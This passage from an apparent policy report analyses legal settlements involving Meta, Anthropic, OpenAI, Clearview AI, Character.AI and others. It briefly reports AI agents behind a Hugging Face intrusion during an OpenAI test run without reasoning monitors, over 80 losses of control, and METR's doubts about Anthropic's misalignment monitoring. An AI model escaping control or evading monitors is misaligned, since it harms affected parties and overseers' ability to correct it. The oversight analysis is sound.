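None of the terms described by the states or in the parties' joint motion mentions a chatbot. The motion defines the covered platforms as Facebook and Instagram, so a teenager who reaches the two-hour limit on Instagram should lose access to the chatbot inside it but could still use Meta's separate AI app.

A state might try to use the ban on misleading statements about safety features against a false claim about the chatbot in Instagram, but Meta would point out that the states did not sue over chatbots. Meta's 2020 FTC order reaches further on new products because it requires a privacy review of each one. The terms California lists require Meta to maintain and improve existing content protections for teenagers, but not to review new products.

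This gap matters for anyone copying the settlement, because a list of banned features goes out of date quickly and a company can move its users to a product that is not on it.

### The auditor

An independent auditor, whom Meta and the states choose together and Meta pays, will check compliance. The auditor has broad access to Meta's information and staff resources, can take concerns directly to the attorneys general, and will write five reports. The reports must cover both whether Meta has introduced the new features and whether they work, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026). Judging whether the features work is harder than what PwC had to do when it assessed Facebook's privacy program.

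A bipartisan committee of six attorneys general works with the auditor. Swift (2026), reporting for the news service MLex, found that Meta whistleblowers considered the auditor a key part of the deal, though nobody thought the provision was perfect. Swift also notes that New Mexico had been unable to get comparable enforcement terms in the court order it won earlier the same month.

If the auditor finds a failure, Meta has 30 days to propose a plan for correcting it, and the plan has to be approved within 90. Either side must give 30 days' notice before taking a dispute further. These steps let the parties fix honest mistakes without a judge, but they also mean that a breach could continue for months before a court considered it. A correction that came after a year of letters between lawyers would do much less for a child who is 13 now.

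IAPP reports that the auditor will assess Meta for only the first five of the ten years its obligations last. After that, the states will have to find breaches through their own investigations, whistleblowers or complaints from parents.

### What happens if Meta breaks the agreement

The accounts of the settlement published by the parties and Calvert mention no stipulated penalty. A state that wanted money for a breach would have to ask Judge Gonzalez Rogers to hold Meta in contempt, so Meta cannot calculate in advance what a breach would cost. That uncertainty may worry its lawyers, but a product manager weighing a deadline against growth targets has no penalty figure to include in the comparison.

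Several of the duties would have suited a fixed charge. Anyone with access to the records can count how many reports Meta answered within six hours, and the age checks have numerical limits. The states could have followed Volkswagen's decree, which set a fixed charge for each percentage point by which the company missed its target for repairing or buying back cars.

It is too early to know whether Meta is complying. The agreement took effect on August 27, 2026, and the time limits are not due until February 27, 2027, so the auditor will have little to measure before then.

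### The clauses about Google and TikTok

Meta is holding back about $5 billion of the $17.1 billion. Calvert puts the amount at $5.3 billion, slightly more than the figure in the payment schedule. Meta owes this money only if Google and TikTok both adopt similar daily limits, night blocks and age checks, and each pays about $5.3 billion into the same fund.

Meta openly appealed to its two rivals to join, even though their agreement would cost it another $5 billion and cut its teenage users' time to an hour a day. A teenager who is locked out of Instagram after two hours can move to TikTok, so Meta may think that equal rules are worth $5 billion. It may also expect its rivals to refuse, in which case the appeal costs it nothing and makes them look less responsible.

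Another clause gives Meta the benefit of any better terms its rivals obtain. If the states let TikTok have a three-hour limit, Meta could ask for three hours too. A softer deal with TikTok would also weaken the deal with Meta, which gives the states a reason to hold firm that they can cite to TikTok. The clause helps Meta if the states instead tire of litigation and settle with its rivals on easier terms.

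The states present the deal as a first step. The Wisconsin Department of Justice calls it a "down payment" on safer social media across the industry. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Dave Sunday, said after the settlement that "our battle does not end here". Google and TikTok must each weigh a bill of about $5.3 billion against the chance of a trial like Meta's.

### Praise and criticism

The Wisconsin announcement also describes the changes as "more significant and comprehensive" than any court had previously ordered. The officials who negotiated the deal are not neutral, but the comparison with New Mexico partly supports their claim. The settling states are guaranteed about $42 per resident, compared with about $440 per resident in New Mexico's judgment, but they got a stronger system for checking what Meta does.

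Critics think the sum is too small for a company of Meta's size, and the payments are small relative to its revenue. Defenders of the states could reply that Meta will also lose advertising revenue, because the time limits reduce the number of advertisements that teenagers see for ten years. That is plausible but unproven, since nobody outside Meta can say how large the loss will be and the states have published no estimate.

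A second group of critics objects to regulation by lawsuit. Calvert, who studies free speech law, lists the complaints that some of the changes would violate the First Amendment if a legislature imposed them, and that the deal amounts to "regulatory capture via litigation", with Meta helping to write rules for its rivals. The usual answer is that Meta consented, and a company may limit its own service. That answer is less convincing for teenagers, who also have a right to read and speak but took no part in the negotiations. It works better against the complaint about regulatory capture, because Google and TikTok can still refuse such terms and defend themselves in court.

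In *Meta settlement marks latest state success, independent of US government*, Wilts, Vasant and colleagues (2026) treat the deal as a sign that states are now curbing corporate power without federal help. Whether that is good depends partly on the alternative, and if the states had waited for Congress, the two-hour limit would not exist.

The privacy objection is the most specific. Meta has to analyse children's data to recognise them, and COPPA restricts this without parental consent. ComplexDiscovery reports that the settling attorneys general gave up children's privacy claims over the data needed for the under-13 model, and that Meta's duty to build the prototype depends on that release. States that had sued Meta for collecting children's data therefore agreed not to sue over some of it. The release is narrow, covers only Meta and other named parties, and includes a deletion rule. It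 does not bind the FTC, which also enforces COPPA and did not sign.

Adults who want to stay anonymous also lose some privacy, because software that looks for teenagers has to examine everyone. An AI developer that agreed to keep children away from a chatbot would face the same trade-off, and its users' conversations may be more private than social media posts.

### What explains the terms

Meta and the states were already talking in 2024 but did not sign until August 2026. By then the expected judgment had changed, and so had how soon it would arrive. The judge's June rulings had gone against Meta, the New Mexico judgment followed in August, and then the trial opened and a senior executive was on the stand. The size of the theoretical penalty does not explain the timing, because the maximum penalties in state law and Meta's large number of young users were much the same in 2024 as in August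 2026.

Nominal exposure may still have affected the settlement indirectly. The $1.4 trillion figure gave journalists a headline and Meta's directors a reason to ask their lawyers about the worst case. In theory, even a small chance of a ruinous award would raise the amount Meta was willing to pay. But the judge had called the proposed penalties extreme in open court, and Meta's lawyers could reasonably have concluded that an award anywhere near $1.4 trillion was very unlikely.

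The four trial states were the only ones whose consumer-law claims were before the jury, so the trillion-dollar exposure came from their claims alone. They are guaranteed about $48 per resident, compared with about $40 for the other settling governments. They received about a fifth more because of their large claims and trial preparation, though part of the difference may cover legal costs. The other governments would probably have received less if the four had never gone to trial, but they did not need such large claims of their own before a jury to receive their share.

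The states' joint action explains the settlement's terms better than its timing. News From The States quotes the District of Columbia's attorney general, Brian Schwalb, calling the effort "successful, coordinated." No single state could have offered Meta a settlement with 47, and a company that runs one app for the whole country would rather redesign it once than negotiate dozens of different limits. New Mexico acted alone and got no comparable auditor, but its terms also came from a court rather than a negotiation, so either difference could be the reason.

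The states' allegations also shaped the terms. Under the legal test the parties cited in their joint motion, a judge can enter a consent judgment if it falls within the general scope of the case made in the complaint. The states had accused Meta of deceiving the public and of unfairly building features that "induce compulsive use" in minors, and the time limits directly address the second accusation. A complaint about false statements alone would have given weaker support for a two-hour limit. An attorney general who wants an AI developer to change how it tests its models therefore has good reason to allege unsafe testing from the start, as California did against OpenAI, instead of relying on a deception claim because it carries the largest maximum penalty.

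The settlement's detail suggests that much of the text existed before the trial. Technical experts had spent two years on the error ceilings for age checks and the timetable for a new model, and nobody could have written these terms in the eight days after the trial opened. The trial seems to have determined when Meta signed and perhaps how much it paid, but most of what Meta promised to do came from the long negotiation.

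## Settlements reached with AI developers

Meta's settlement with the states limits its social media apps, not its AI systems. The two most important agreements signed by AI developers took opposite forms. Anthropic faced copyright claims of up to $72 billion, paid $1.5 billion and changed very little about how it builds its models. OpenAI faced no penalty when it asked two states to let it restructure, but it agreed that a committee of its nonprofit board could stop a model's release.

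### Anthropic and the authors

Anthropic downloaded books from two pirate libraries, LibGen and PiLiMi. In 2024 the writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued the company for copyright infringement. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that AI companies can train models on books they bought legally but not on pirated ones, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic therefore still faced a trial over the pirated copies.

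Owners of a registered copyright can claim a fixed sum for each work without proving a loss. The usual range is $750 to $30,000 per work, and a court can award up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) puts the number of eligible works at 482,460. The nominal exposure therefore ranged from $362 million at $750 per work to $72.4 billion at $150,000 per work.

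Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,100 per work. That is 98% below nominal exposure but more than four times the $362 million minimum, and Alsup noted that $750 is the most common award in copyright cases. If the authors had an even chance of winning at trial, an average award of about $6,200 per work would make the expected judgment $1.5 billion. An award of that size was quite possible for copying on this scale, so the 98% discount is not a sign that the authors settled for too little.

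### What class certification changed

In July 2025 Judge Alsup certified Bartz v. Anthropic as a class action, which let the three authors sue on behalf of every owner of an eligible book. If the three had ten eligible books between them, Anthropic risked between $7,500 and $1.5 million in statutory damages at their trial before certification, and between $362 million and $72.4 billion after it. The range rose only because one trial would now decide claims over more works; the law and Anthropic's past conduct were the same. The two sides signed a term sheet the following month.

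The minimum award probably mattered as much as the maximum. A judge in a consumer-law case can cut the penalty per violation until the total seems fair, as the New Jersey court did in the car dealer's case. Copyright law gives a court much less room to do this. If Anthropic lost, it would owe at least $750 per work, or at least $200 if it could show that it had infringed innocently. Certification therefore raised the expected judgment along with the nominal exposure.

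Anthropic still had two ways to reduce the threat. It had asked a federal appeals court to review the certification, and both sides had finished filing their arguments on that request when they settled. If it lost at trial, it could also have argued that a verdict of many billions violated due process. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case after Alsup retired, cited both risks when she explained why $1.5 billion was a fair result for the authors.

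Anthropic was also under pressure that summer from the approaching trial and from the fair-use ruling, which had just gone against it on the pirated copies. But only class certification multiplied the amount at stake by tens of thousands, and few companies would go to trial facing a minimum loss of $362 million if they could avoid it.

### What Anthropic has to do differently

The settlement requires Anthropic to destroy its pirated copies of the class members' books. Anthropic stated in the agreement that it had not used any part of the two pirate datasets to train a commercially released model. If that is true, destroying the files will not affect any product it sells.

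The settlement does not restrict training on books that Anthropic acquires lawfully or the content of Claude's answers. Authors gave up their claims over past copying of the listed books, but they can still sue over Claude's outputs and anything Anthropic did on or after August 25, 2025. Owners of books not on the list gave up no claims.

Some authors who objected to the settlement asked for new licensing schemes, credit for sources in Claude's answers, an end to training on scanned books, and the deletion of models. Martínez-Olguín rejected these requests as beyond the scope of the settlement. Alsup had already ruled that training on purchased books was lawful, so the authors had little to offer Anthropic in return for limits on such training. That ruling does not bind other courts, as Silicon Canals points out, so another developer might have more reason to bargain over training.

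Martínez-Olguín gave final approval to the Anthropic settlement on July 20, 2026. She awarded the authors' lawyers about $101.5 million of the $187.5 million they had requested. Owners had claimed 91.3% of the listed works by April. Three appeals followed in August, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). Two came from law firms that want a share of the fees, and the third came from a class member who objects to the exclusion of unregistered books and to the size of the payments.

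Under the agreement, authors get their money only after any appeals against the approval end, and in early September it was unclear whether all three appeals would cause a delay. Anthropic is paying into the fund in four instalments, which began with $300 million in October 2025 and end in September 2027. It is still exposed to claims from the owners of 1,802 works who opted out in time, which could reach $270 million at $150,000 per work. About 100 authors and publishers who opted out have already filed their own suits.

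### OpenAI's agreements with Delaware and California

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. It later set up a for-profit business under the nonprofit's control. In 2024 it proposed to turn that business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and to end the nonprofit's oversight of it.

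State attorneys general supervise charities, so Delaware's Kathy Jennings and California's Rob Bonta could object to OpenAI's restructuring plan and ask a court to stop it. Jennings opened her review in October 2024. After she and Bonta pressed OpenAI, the company announced in 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In October 2025, the two attorneys general agreed not to object in return for a list of commitments.

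OpenAI stood to lose the restructuring that put it on a path to selling shares to the public. No fine was at issue, so there was no violation count to argue over. An official can follow through on this kind of threat more easily than on a trillion-dollar claim, but the states would still have had to win in court if OpenAI had gone ahead.

The main safety terms, from Delaware's announcement and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), are:

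- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures, including a halt to a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- On safety and security issues, the directors of the for-profit company may consider only the mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives the same safety information as its directors.
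- Within a year, the nonprofit must have at least one more director who does not sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before it changes the company's mission, hands over control of the company or weakens the nonprofit's right to appoint directors.
- Senior executives must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and the company must publish a report each year on progress toward its mission.

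Much of this list preserved protections that OpenAI already had. The committee's authority dates from September 2024, and the California memorandum describes the power to halt releases as one that the committee "has and will continue to have". The states stopped OpenAI from removing these protections and made it answerable to them if it tried later. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the advocacy group Not For Private Gain called the result a substantial improvement on the original proposal, though it thinks the restructuring contradicts OpenAI's charitable mission. It also noted that the nonprofit used to have management control of the whole business and now has approval rights only over safety and security decisions.

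### How the states can enforce the OpenAI terms

Under the California memorandum, disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court, and neither side can end the agreement alone. The memorandum contains no fine, stipulated penalty or independent assessor. Bonta can hire experts at OpenAI's expense, but only to review the transactions that require 21 days' notice, so he cannot use that clause to have experts inspect a model test.

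The memorandum is a contract, not a consent decree, so breaching it is not contempt of court. Bonta would first have to persuade a judge to order OpenAI to comply, and could seek contempt only if OpenAI disobeyed that order. Both attorneys general can also act against the nonprofit's directors for neglecting their duty to the mission, as they can with any charity they supervise.

Some of the terms would be hard to enforce in any court. OpenAI promised to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others", and almost any safety measure would satisfy that promise. The scope of the committee's authority depends partly on a 2024 board document that OpenAI has not published.

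Critics also doubt that the nonprofit will use its powers, because nearly all its directors sit on the company's board. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the for-profit business.

Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that Kolter testified in 2026, in the trial of Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said its requests for more information had delayed other models too, and that nobody had pushed back. His testimony is limited evidence, because he chairs the committee and gave few details, but a delayed release is the kind of costly result that a regulator would want from a safety commitment.

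The committee's powers did not prevent the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI's staff linked suspicious agent activity to a test on June 27, 2026, about two weeks before the attack, and advised that the test did not need to be stopped. OpenAI did not run its monitors of the models' written reasoning on those tests. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs. It also found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are part-time directors, has its own staff.

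OpenAI has met at least one of the easily checked terms. On September 9, 2026, it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. That was about six weeks before the deadline, and two of the nonprofit's 11 directors are now independent of the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year.

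Since the intrusion, both states have relied on powers they had before the agreements. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reports that Delaware has served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. California sued under general law. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. If this is true, the right to quarterly meetings did not get Bonta the records he needed.

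### Clearview AI

Clearview AI has collected billions of photos of faces from the internet and sells access to them, mainly to police forces. Its case is an example of the judgment-proof problem. If one million Illinois residents were affected, Clearview's exposure under the state biometric privacy law that White Castle and BNSF faced would be $1 billion to $5 billion. In January 2024 the company was worth about $225 million and had little cash.

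People whose photos Clearview had used filed a class action against it, covering almost anyone whose face had appeared online. Instead of cash, their lawyers accepted a 23% stake in the company, worth about $51.75 million at the 2024 valuation, according to the law firm Constangy's *Moving ahead*. Class members would be paid only after certain events, such as a stock market listing. The settlement did not require Clearview to change its business.

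An equity stake lets a company settle when it lacks cash, but it gives the victims a financial interest in the growth of the product they sued over. A bipartisan coalition of states supported the class members who objected, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025). The states argued that the deal was unfair because it didn't order Clearview to stop using people's faces, and that Clearview should at least let everyone opt out.

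In January 2026 the appeals judges pressed the objectors' lawyer to say what would be fair, since Clearview might go bankrupt and pay nothing (Bott, 2026, *7th Circ. Weighs 'Unprecedented' Clearview AI Privacy Deal*). That July the court set aside the approval, so the class settlement is not in force. Judge Hamilton (2026) wrote that neither the equity stake nor the lack of an injunction was inherently a problem. The court objected to the procedure because the nationwide class and the state groups had not had separate representatives (Maatman, Ryan and Zmick, 2026, *Seventh Circuit Undoes Novel Privacy Class Settlement*).

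In an earlier case, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, asked an Illinois court to make Clearview stop collecting people's faceprints without consent. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop selling its database to private organizations. According to Biometric Update's *US biometric data privacy lawsuit against Clearview concludes after 5 years*, this "significantly impacted the relief possible" for the class action. The restriction shrank Clearview's market, which left less money for the people who sued for damages.

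France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands have fined Clearview nearly €100 million in total, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). The Dutch fine was €30.5 million (Fortune, 2024). But Clearview had not paid any of these fines by April 2025, according to an investigation by the Greek newsroom Solomon (2025) and the Italian outlet IrpiMedia. Clearview is an American company, and a European regulator cannot seize assets in the United States on its own authority.

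In October 2025 the privacy group Noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria that could expose Clearview's executives to prison. Executives who want to travel to Europe may take that risk more seriously than a fine the company can ignore.

### Two smaller state settlements

In September 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose AI summarizes patient records for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, and Texas alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid nothing. It agreed to tell hospitals about harmful uses of its products, and either to explain how it calculates any accuracy figure it advertises or to have an independent auditor check the figure.

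Texas can seek up to $10,000 per violation of its consumer law. Four hospitals used Pieces' product, so the exposure was up to $40,000 if a court counted one violation per hospital, and could have been millions if it counted every summary. The settlement terms would have made sense at either figure, because publishing a method is a small burden for Pieces and hospitals need it to judge whether they can rely on the summaries.

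Massachusetts obtained stronger terms in 2025 from Earnest, a student loan company. The state alleged that Earnest had failed to test its AI lending models for discrimination, and that data on default rates at applicants' colleges had disadvantaged some racial groups. Earnest paid $2.5 million, according to *Massachusetts Settles AI Bias Case with Student Loan Firm* (Today's General Counsel, 2025). At the state's maximum of $5,000 per violation, that equals the penalty for 500 violations.

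Earnest must now test its models for fair lending every year, remove certain variables, set up procedures for governing its AI and send compliance reports to the attorney general. The annual test is a safety commitment, although it applies to a lender's scoring model rather than a general-purpose system.

### The agreements compared

| Company and claimant | Nominal exposure | Sum paid or agreed | What the company must do differently |
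|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: authors and publishers | $72.4 billion | $1.5 billion | Destroy pirated copies |
| OpenAI: California and Delaware | None | None | Keep a nonprofit committee that can halt releases; ignore shareholders' interests on safety issues; give notice of major changes |
| Clearview: ACLU | None, since the ACLU wanted an injunction | No damages | Stop selling its database to private organizations |
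| Clearview: class action | $1,000 to $5,000 per violation in Illinois, no agreed total | 23% stake worth about $51.75 million, approval since set aside | Nothing |
| Pieces: Texas | $10,000 per violation, no agreed total | None | Explain its accuracy figures or have an auditor check them |
| Earnest: Massachusetts | $5,000 per violation, no agreed total | $2.5 million | Test models every year, remove variables, report to the state |

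Anthropic and OpenAI are the only frontier developers in the table. Anthropic had the largest exposure and made no safety commitments, while OpenAI made several without the prospect of a penalty. So the table has no example of a frontier developer accepting safety commitments under the threat of a large fine. The state suits against OpenAI could produce one, and 42 attorneys general were investigating the company by June 2026 (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*).

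### Why private claimants take money and regulators ask for conduct

Lawyers in a class action are usually paid out of the money they recover. Anthropic's promise to destroy some files added nothing to the fund from which the authors' lawyers took their fee, and a promise to test its models would not have added to it either.

Money is also easier to divide among people who want different things. Some of the authors who objected in the Anthropic case wanted a licensing scheme and others wanted Anthropic to delete its models, so they could not have agreed on one conduct term, but $3,000 would be useful to each of them.

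Most of the benefit of a safer model also goes to people outside the class. A regulator acts for all of them, but a novelist whose book Anthropic copied would get a tiny fraction of that benefit and would be sensible to prefer cash.

Officials have different incentives from a class of plaintiffs because voters may blame them if a company they settled with later causes a disaster. Their offices can still check compliance five years after a settlement, whereas a class has no reason to stay organized once its members are paid. Some officials can also withhold something the company needs, as Jennings and Bonta could.

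The claimant's purpose seems to matter more than whether the claimant is public or private. The ACLU is a private group, but it sued to change what Clearview did and obtained a stricter limit than the class action won. The states that settled with Meta sought and obtained both money and conduct terms.

### The risk of generalizing from these cases

Lawyers and journalists write about settlements with large sums or unusual terms, so the well-known cases are not typical. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Privacy, Security and AI Enforcement Report* (2026) tracked 259 state investigations and enforcement actions on these subjects from 2020 to April 2026, 63 of which had led to a payment. The average payment was $87.5 million but the median was $1.2 million, because 12 large settlements accounted for 96% of the money. Some of the other 196 cases may still end in a payment.

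The same report counted only 36 state activities concerning AI, including guidance and warnings as well as cases, and classed three of them as being about model safety. Private settlements are often confidential, so nobody can count how many contain conduct terms.

The OpenAI agreements may also be hard to repeat. Most AI developers have never been controlled by a charity, so an attorney general who supervises charities has no similar transaction to block. A regulator would need to control some other permission that the developer wants, and few American regulators do.

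The table also does not show that large exposure leads to weak conduct terms. The authors accused Anthropic of copying books, and nobody in that case alleged that its models were dangerous. Even if the exposure had been ten times larger, the authors would have had no reason to ask for safety tests.

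## Bargaining power between regulators and AI developers

Nominal exposure does not explain why OpenAI made safety commitments and Anthropic made none. In the bargaining models described earlier, a settlement also depends on what each side knows, what it can spend, how much it can lose and what it can do if the talks fail.

### Information

US regulators can demand documents and testimony before they file a case, as the FTC has done with OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission can go further with general-purpose models. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the EU AI Act, it can request documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can fine a developer that refuses or gives misleading answers.

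A regulator still has to know what to ask for, and much of what it learns comes from the company. California's figure of more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI came from OpenAI's own account to investigators. SB 53 also relies on developers to disclose the evidence for their own safety practices. Checking what companies report is less developed than disclosure. Singer and colleagues want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

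In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, reviewed the section on high-stakes settings in an Anthropic report. The report claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

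An attorney general with only the public report would therefore have overrated that monitoring. The uninformed side in Bebchuk's model is in the same position and has to guess how much to demand. METR could judge the monitoring more accurately because Anthropic gave it access. None of the three state frontier laws requires developers to give an outside reviewer access until the Illinois audit duty begins in 2028.

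### Staff and money

The FTC asked Congress for $383.6 million for fiscal year 2026, enough for about 1,100 staff, who also police mergers and scams across the economy. Meta takes in that much revenue in about 17 hours, and OpenAI, with revenue of about $13 billion in 2025, took 11 days. The EU's AI Office had a little over 125 staff in 2025, according to the Commission. The California Department of Justice spends more than $1 billion a year, but most of that pays for criminal investigators, crime laboratories and lawyers who represent the state.

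AI developers do not publish their legal spending. The nearest public figure is the $101.5 million that the judge awarded the authors' lawyers in the Anthropic case, more than a quarter of the FTC's annual budget request. That fee compensated them partly for the risk of earning nothing, so Anthropic's own lawyers probably cost less. Companies can also spend money to change the rules. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who want a single national AI policy.

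Regulators and AI developers also compete for the same few experts. Since working on the report by Singer and colleagues, one of its writers has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53. Another has joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI.

A regulator can still win against a richer company. New Mexico, with about two million people, won judgments of $942 million and $25 billion against Meta. States can hire private law firms that take a share of the winnings, as many did against tobacco and opioid companies, although these firms have the same reason as class-action lawyers to prefer cash to conduct terms. States can also share lawyers. In the bankruptcy of the chatbot company Character.AI, one lawyer at the National Association of Attorneys General signed the first filing for 36 jurisdictions, as Rijo reports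 in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (2026).

### Character.AI and the limits of a large claim

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, including cartoon heroes and supposed therapists. Two former Google researchers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded the company in 2021, and investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023 (Koebler, 2026, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*). In August 2024 Google rehired the founders and reportedly paid about $2.7 billion for a license to the technology, with much of that money going to shareholders. The company had therefore lost its founders and paid out much of its value to investors before anyone sued it.

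Megan Garcia's family was the first to sue, two months later. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts before he died by suicide. Families in Texas sued that December and also named Google and the two founders. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims. Later that year the company barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

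Garcia's case and four related suits settled in principle in January 2026, according to *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*. The terms are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether they require any changes in the companies' conduct. Character.AI made its largest known safety change voluntarily, before the settlement.

Several states opened investigations after Garcia sued, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). On January 8, 2026, Kentucky filed what Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls the first state action against an AI chatbot. The complaint names Character.AI and both founders, who may be better able to pay than the company. In May, Pennsylvania's medical board brought a case over a character that allegedly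 claimed to be a licensed doctor. Other states tried to negotiate terms with the company but later told the bankruptcy court that the two sides "could not reach agreement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. It blamed high development costs as well as legal and regulatory pressure. Koebler reports that the company said its business would have been unsustainable even without the legal problems.

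Company records cited by Kentucky listed more than 2.1 million US accounts whose holders had declared an age under 18. At California's rate of $2,500 per violation, one violation for each account would give the states a theoretical claim of $5.25 billion. The December auction brought in $44.7 million in cash, less than 1% of that sum and less than the company's debts. In a liquidation, US bankruptcy law also ranks government fines behind the claims of ordinary creditors, unless the fine compensates for an actual loss. The states would probably have collected as little on a claim of $5 billion as on a claim of $50 million.

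This is an example of Shavell's judgment-proof problem at an AI company, with one difference. Although bankruptcy stops a state from collecting a penalty, the state can still sue to enforce consumer law. The states could no longer threaten the company financially, but they could still object to the sale that followed.

### Conditions on the sale

Two days after the bankruptcy filing, 39 states and the District of Columbia told the court that any buyer of the app or its data would have to meet nine conditions. These included:

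- age checks that do not rely only on the birthdate a user enters;
- limits on open-ended chats with minors;
- removal of characters that pose as therapists, doctors or lawyers;
- a ban on training models with chats beyond what users had consented to;
- a chance for all users to delete their data before a sale.

The company had already adopted some protections, but a new owner could have dropped them. The company also wanted to sell its assets "free and clear" of earlier claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), so a buyer would not inherit liability for what the chatbots had already done.

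The states did badly at first. Judge Brendan Shannon signaled on October 30 that he would overrule their objections to the bidding rules. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the standard contract for bidders, filed on November 5, contained none of the states' nine user data conditions. Disney had offered $20 million for a license to some of the technology and, according to PPC Land, had also budgeted $180 million for Character.AI's staff. Creditors and states have no claim on what a new employer pays its staff, so most of the value Disney saw in the company was out of their reach.

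Smirks and Pangs Acquisition made the opening bid of $10 million for Character.AI's app and its users' conversations. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that the company was one day old when Character.AI chose it, and that the proposed contract did not require it to keep the existing privacy protections. By then, 42 attorneys general opposed the sale. They asked the judge to exclude children's conversations and other sensitive data, along with any models trained on them. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, notes that they cited the FTC's model-deletion orders against Everalbum and WW.

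Pressure from the states had some effect. At their urging, the court ordered the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman, an outside expert who reviews the sale (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). The judge also made the company identify the bidder's backer, the New York investment firm Octave Advisors, as a condition of approving the opening bid (Harrison Dupré (2026), *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

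On December 2, Character.AI announced that Smirks and Pangs had won with a bid of more than $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash portion at $24.7 million. Disney won its license for $20 million. According to Character.AI's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. Two days earlier, Hong had reported that those users' conversations were for sale.

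This is probably the states' main gain, although the ombudsman and the press were also pushing for it. It does not seem to have cost the creditors much, since the cash offer for the app rose from $10 million to $24.7 million during the auction. But it leaves gaps. The states believe that the company classed many children as adults because it had no adequate age checks from 2022 to 2025, and those accounts will go to the buyer. The buyer will also get the AI models, which may have been trained on children's chats. The judge will consider the sale on December 7 and 8, and the company expects to complete it around the end of the month. Any privacy protection not required by his order or existing law will be voluntary for the buyer.

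State attorneys general had tried this approach before. In 2025 they objected when the bankrupt genetic testing company 23andMe proposed to sell its customers' data (*The States' Objection to the Debtors' Proposed Sale of Customers' Assets* (2025)). The eventual buyer, a nonprofit controlled by the company's co-founder, promised to honor the existing privacy policy and let customers delete their data. The same year, 25 states and Washington, DC opposed a bankrupt solar lender's sale of loans to keep the buyers answerable to borrowers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Solar Mosaic's Proposed Loan Sale Prompts Pushback From States* (2025). Such conditions can protect data, but they come after the harm and work only if a buyer wants the business enough to accept them.

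### What each side can do if talks fail

A developer that dislikes a state's terms can hope that the federal government will take away the state's power to set them. In 2025 the House passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That December President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considers onerous. It cannot cancel a state statute by itself, because that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling.

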